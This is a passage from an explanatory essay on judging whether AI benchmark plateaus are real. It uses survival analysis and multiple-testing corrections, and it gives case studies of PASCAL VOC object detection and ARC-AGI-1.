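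Censoring makes the hazard easy to get wrong. Suppose 100 plateaus have lasted two years. During the third year, 20 end with a new record and 50 last the whole year. For the other 30, the data stop partway through the year.

- If we leave out the 30, the chance of ending in the third year seems to be 20/70, or 29%.
- If we count the 30 as unbroken, it seems to be 20/100, or 20%.
- If the endings and cut-offs come halfway through the year on average, we have watched the plateaus for 10 + 15 + 50 = 75 years in total. The hazard is 20/75 = 0.27 a year, and the chance of ending is 1 − e^(−0.27), or 23%.

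The last method is the right one because it uses the 30 plateaus for as long as we could see them.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) shows how serious the error can be. It examined which features make lines of code last longer before programmers remove them. About three-quarters of the lines were still in place when the data ended. A survival model that used all the lines found six effects. An ordinary regression on only the removed lines reversed the direction of three of them, though the reversed estimates were not statistically significant. In that regression, one type of line that programmers in fact removed faster seemed to last 77% longer. Analysing only the plateaus that ended would risk the same error.

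That survival model was a Cox model, which could also estimate how attempts and headroom affect plateaus:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · e^(*θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂)

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard for a plateau of age *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline that all plateaus share. The features *x*₁ and *x*₂ might be the logarithm of attempts per year and the estimated headroom. The coefficients *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ set how strongly each feature raises or lowers the hazard. If doubling the attempts added 0.7 to the exponent, a plateau would be about twice as likely to end at any moment. We can estimate the coefficients without assuming a shape for the baseline.

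Cut-offs don't bias the estimate when a website closes and all its curves stop on the same day. But if researchers abandon a benchmark because they see no way to improve on it, the estimate will again be too optimistic. It would be better to treat abandonment as a separate outcome and estimate its chances together with those of a new record. We could also measure a plateau's age in attempts, so that periods when nobody is trying don't count.

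Nobody appears to have published a survival analysis of benchmark plateaus, so there is no reliable figure for the chance that a two-year plateau will end.

### Testing many curves at once

A test with a 5% threshold will flag about 5% of curves by chance even if none has stalled. That would be about 33 false alarms among the 654 benchmarks whose curves Ott and colleagues sorted by shape. If the test flagged 60 of these benchmarks, more than half of the flags could be false.

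The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 654 tests, a gap would need a probability below 0.008% to pass, which requires about 9.5 expected records during the plateau. The benchmarks Erdil and Sevilla studied averaged 3.6 improvements over their whole history, so hardly any could pass. A milder remedy controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged curves. It would suit a survey that picks out promising cases to examine by hand.

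Picking the longest gap in one curve's history causes the same problem. That gap is the most extreme of several, so we can't judge it as if we had chosen it in advance.

### Two plateaus that ended

In two well-documented cases, researchers said a field had plateaued or stalled, and a much higher record followed. In both cases the record had risen slowly during the slow years, so neither was strictly an unbroken plateau.

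| Benchmark | Slow years | Record before | Record after | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2010, object detection | 2010–2012 | 40.4% | 53.7% | neural network trained first on ImageNet |
| ARC-AGI-1, private puzzles | 2020–2023 | 33% | 55.5% (November 2024) | test-time training |

**Object detection.** PASCAL VOC was an annual contest in which systems had to draw a box around every object from 20 categories, such as buses and chairs. The score was mean average precision, which rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains that came from combining systems and making minor changes to successful methods.

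Researchers were still entering the contest. In their review of it, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2014) counted 57 detection entries since 2009, or about 14 a year if the count runs to 2012. Scores also had plenty of room to improve. The best score for any kind of object in 2012 was 65%, for aeroplanes, and the best for chairs was under 20%. Some buses, cats and screens that people had been able to label went undetected by all 57 entries.

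The spread of scores was less informative. The top five systems in 2012 had average scores between 36% and 41%. Everingham and colleagues resampled the test images many times to see which differences might be due to chance. On horses, three systems scored between 49% and 51% and any of them could have been the best, but on potted plants one system had a clear lead.

Researchers kept trying to improve on PASCAL VOC, and scores had ample room to rise, which suggested that the flat curve reflected either technical stagnation or a pause. A 2012 result on ImageNet, a related test, was some evidence for a pause. A convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, won by a wide margin. Researchers at that year's workshop argued about whether the result would carry over to finding objects on PASCAL VOC.

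R-CNN took about 2,000 regions of each image that might contain an object, resized each one and passed it through a convolutional network. Girshick and colleagues first trained the network on ImageNet's labelled pictures, then adjusted it to the much smaller PASCAL VOC set. The adjustment alone added eight points.

One comparison shows that the new method mattered more than extra effort. An older system that used the same regions with hand-designed image features scored 35.1%, while R-CNN scored 50.2%, or 53.7% after a final step that corrected the boxes. But R-CNN was also trained on about 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures, so some of the gain came from more data. A curve restricted to systems trained only on the contest's own images would exclude this record.

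**ARC-AGI-1.** Scores had plenty of room to rise here too, but there was weaker evidence that people had tried to raise them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, list three earlier public contests, in 2020, 2022 and 2023 but not 2021, with prizes of $20,000 to $100,000. All three offered far less money than the 2024 contest, so too little effort remained a plausible explanation for the years of slow progress.

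The winner of the 2020 contest scored 20%, but Chollet and colleagues report that combining all the entries could have reached 49%. That is higher than any record before 2024, which suggests that methods already available in 2020 had not reached their limit. Combining entries is a useful check on other plateaus because it can show a minimum amount by which scores could still rise, without an estimate of the highest possible score. Everingham and colleagues combined entries for PASCAL VOC's image-classification task, and their system scored 3.6 points higher on average than the best single entry for each kind of object. It used half of the test labels to learn how to weight the entries, though, so a contestant could not have built it.

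Language models were improving quickly on many benchmarks, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Chollet and colleagues took this slow progress as evidence of a general stall. Someone who considered the other benchmarks comparable would instead have concluded that methods were improving and that ARC-AGI-1 was an exception.

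The method that ended the plateau was already in use during it. The team MindsAI began using test-time training on the puzzles in 2023, when it scored 33%, and raised its score to 55.5% the following year. Chollet and colleagues report that no system that predicts the answer grid directly scored above 11% without this kind of training. This supports the view that a method, and not only effort, had been missing.

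We know about both plateaus because they ended. Other benchmarks may have had as many attempts and as much room for improvement without getting a new record, so these two cases don't show how often such plateaus end.

### What each observation can rule out

In the table below, "temporary pause" means any plateau that a later record will end, whether the cause is stalled methods, lost interest or bad luck. The last column lists the explanations that remain possible if we have only the observation in that row.

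| Observation | Ceiling | Technical stall | Temporary pause | Lost interest | Cannot be separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts steady, from the same groups | fits | fits | fits | doesn't fit | ceiling, stall, pause |
| Attempts fell before the records stopped | possible | possible, but too few attempts to tell | fits | fits | all four |
| Attempts fell well after the records stopped | fits | fits | fits | doesn't explain the start | ceiling, stall, pause |
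| Record close to a well-measured ceiling | fits | unlikely | unlikely | possible if attempts fell | ceiling, lost interest |
| Ample headroom | doesn't fit | fits | fits | fits | stall, pause, lost interest |
| Top scores close together | fits | fits | fits | fits | all four |
| Same methods still improving on similar tests | fits | unlikely | fits | fits | ceiling, pause, lost interest |
| Similar tests also flat despite headroom and steady attempts | possible | fits | fits | possible | all four, with a stall or pause more likely |
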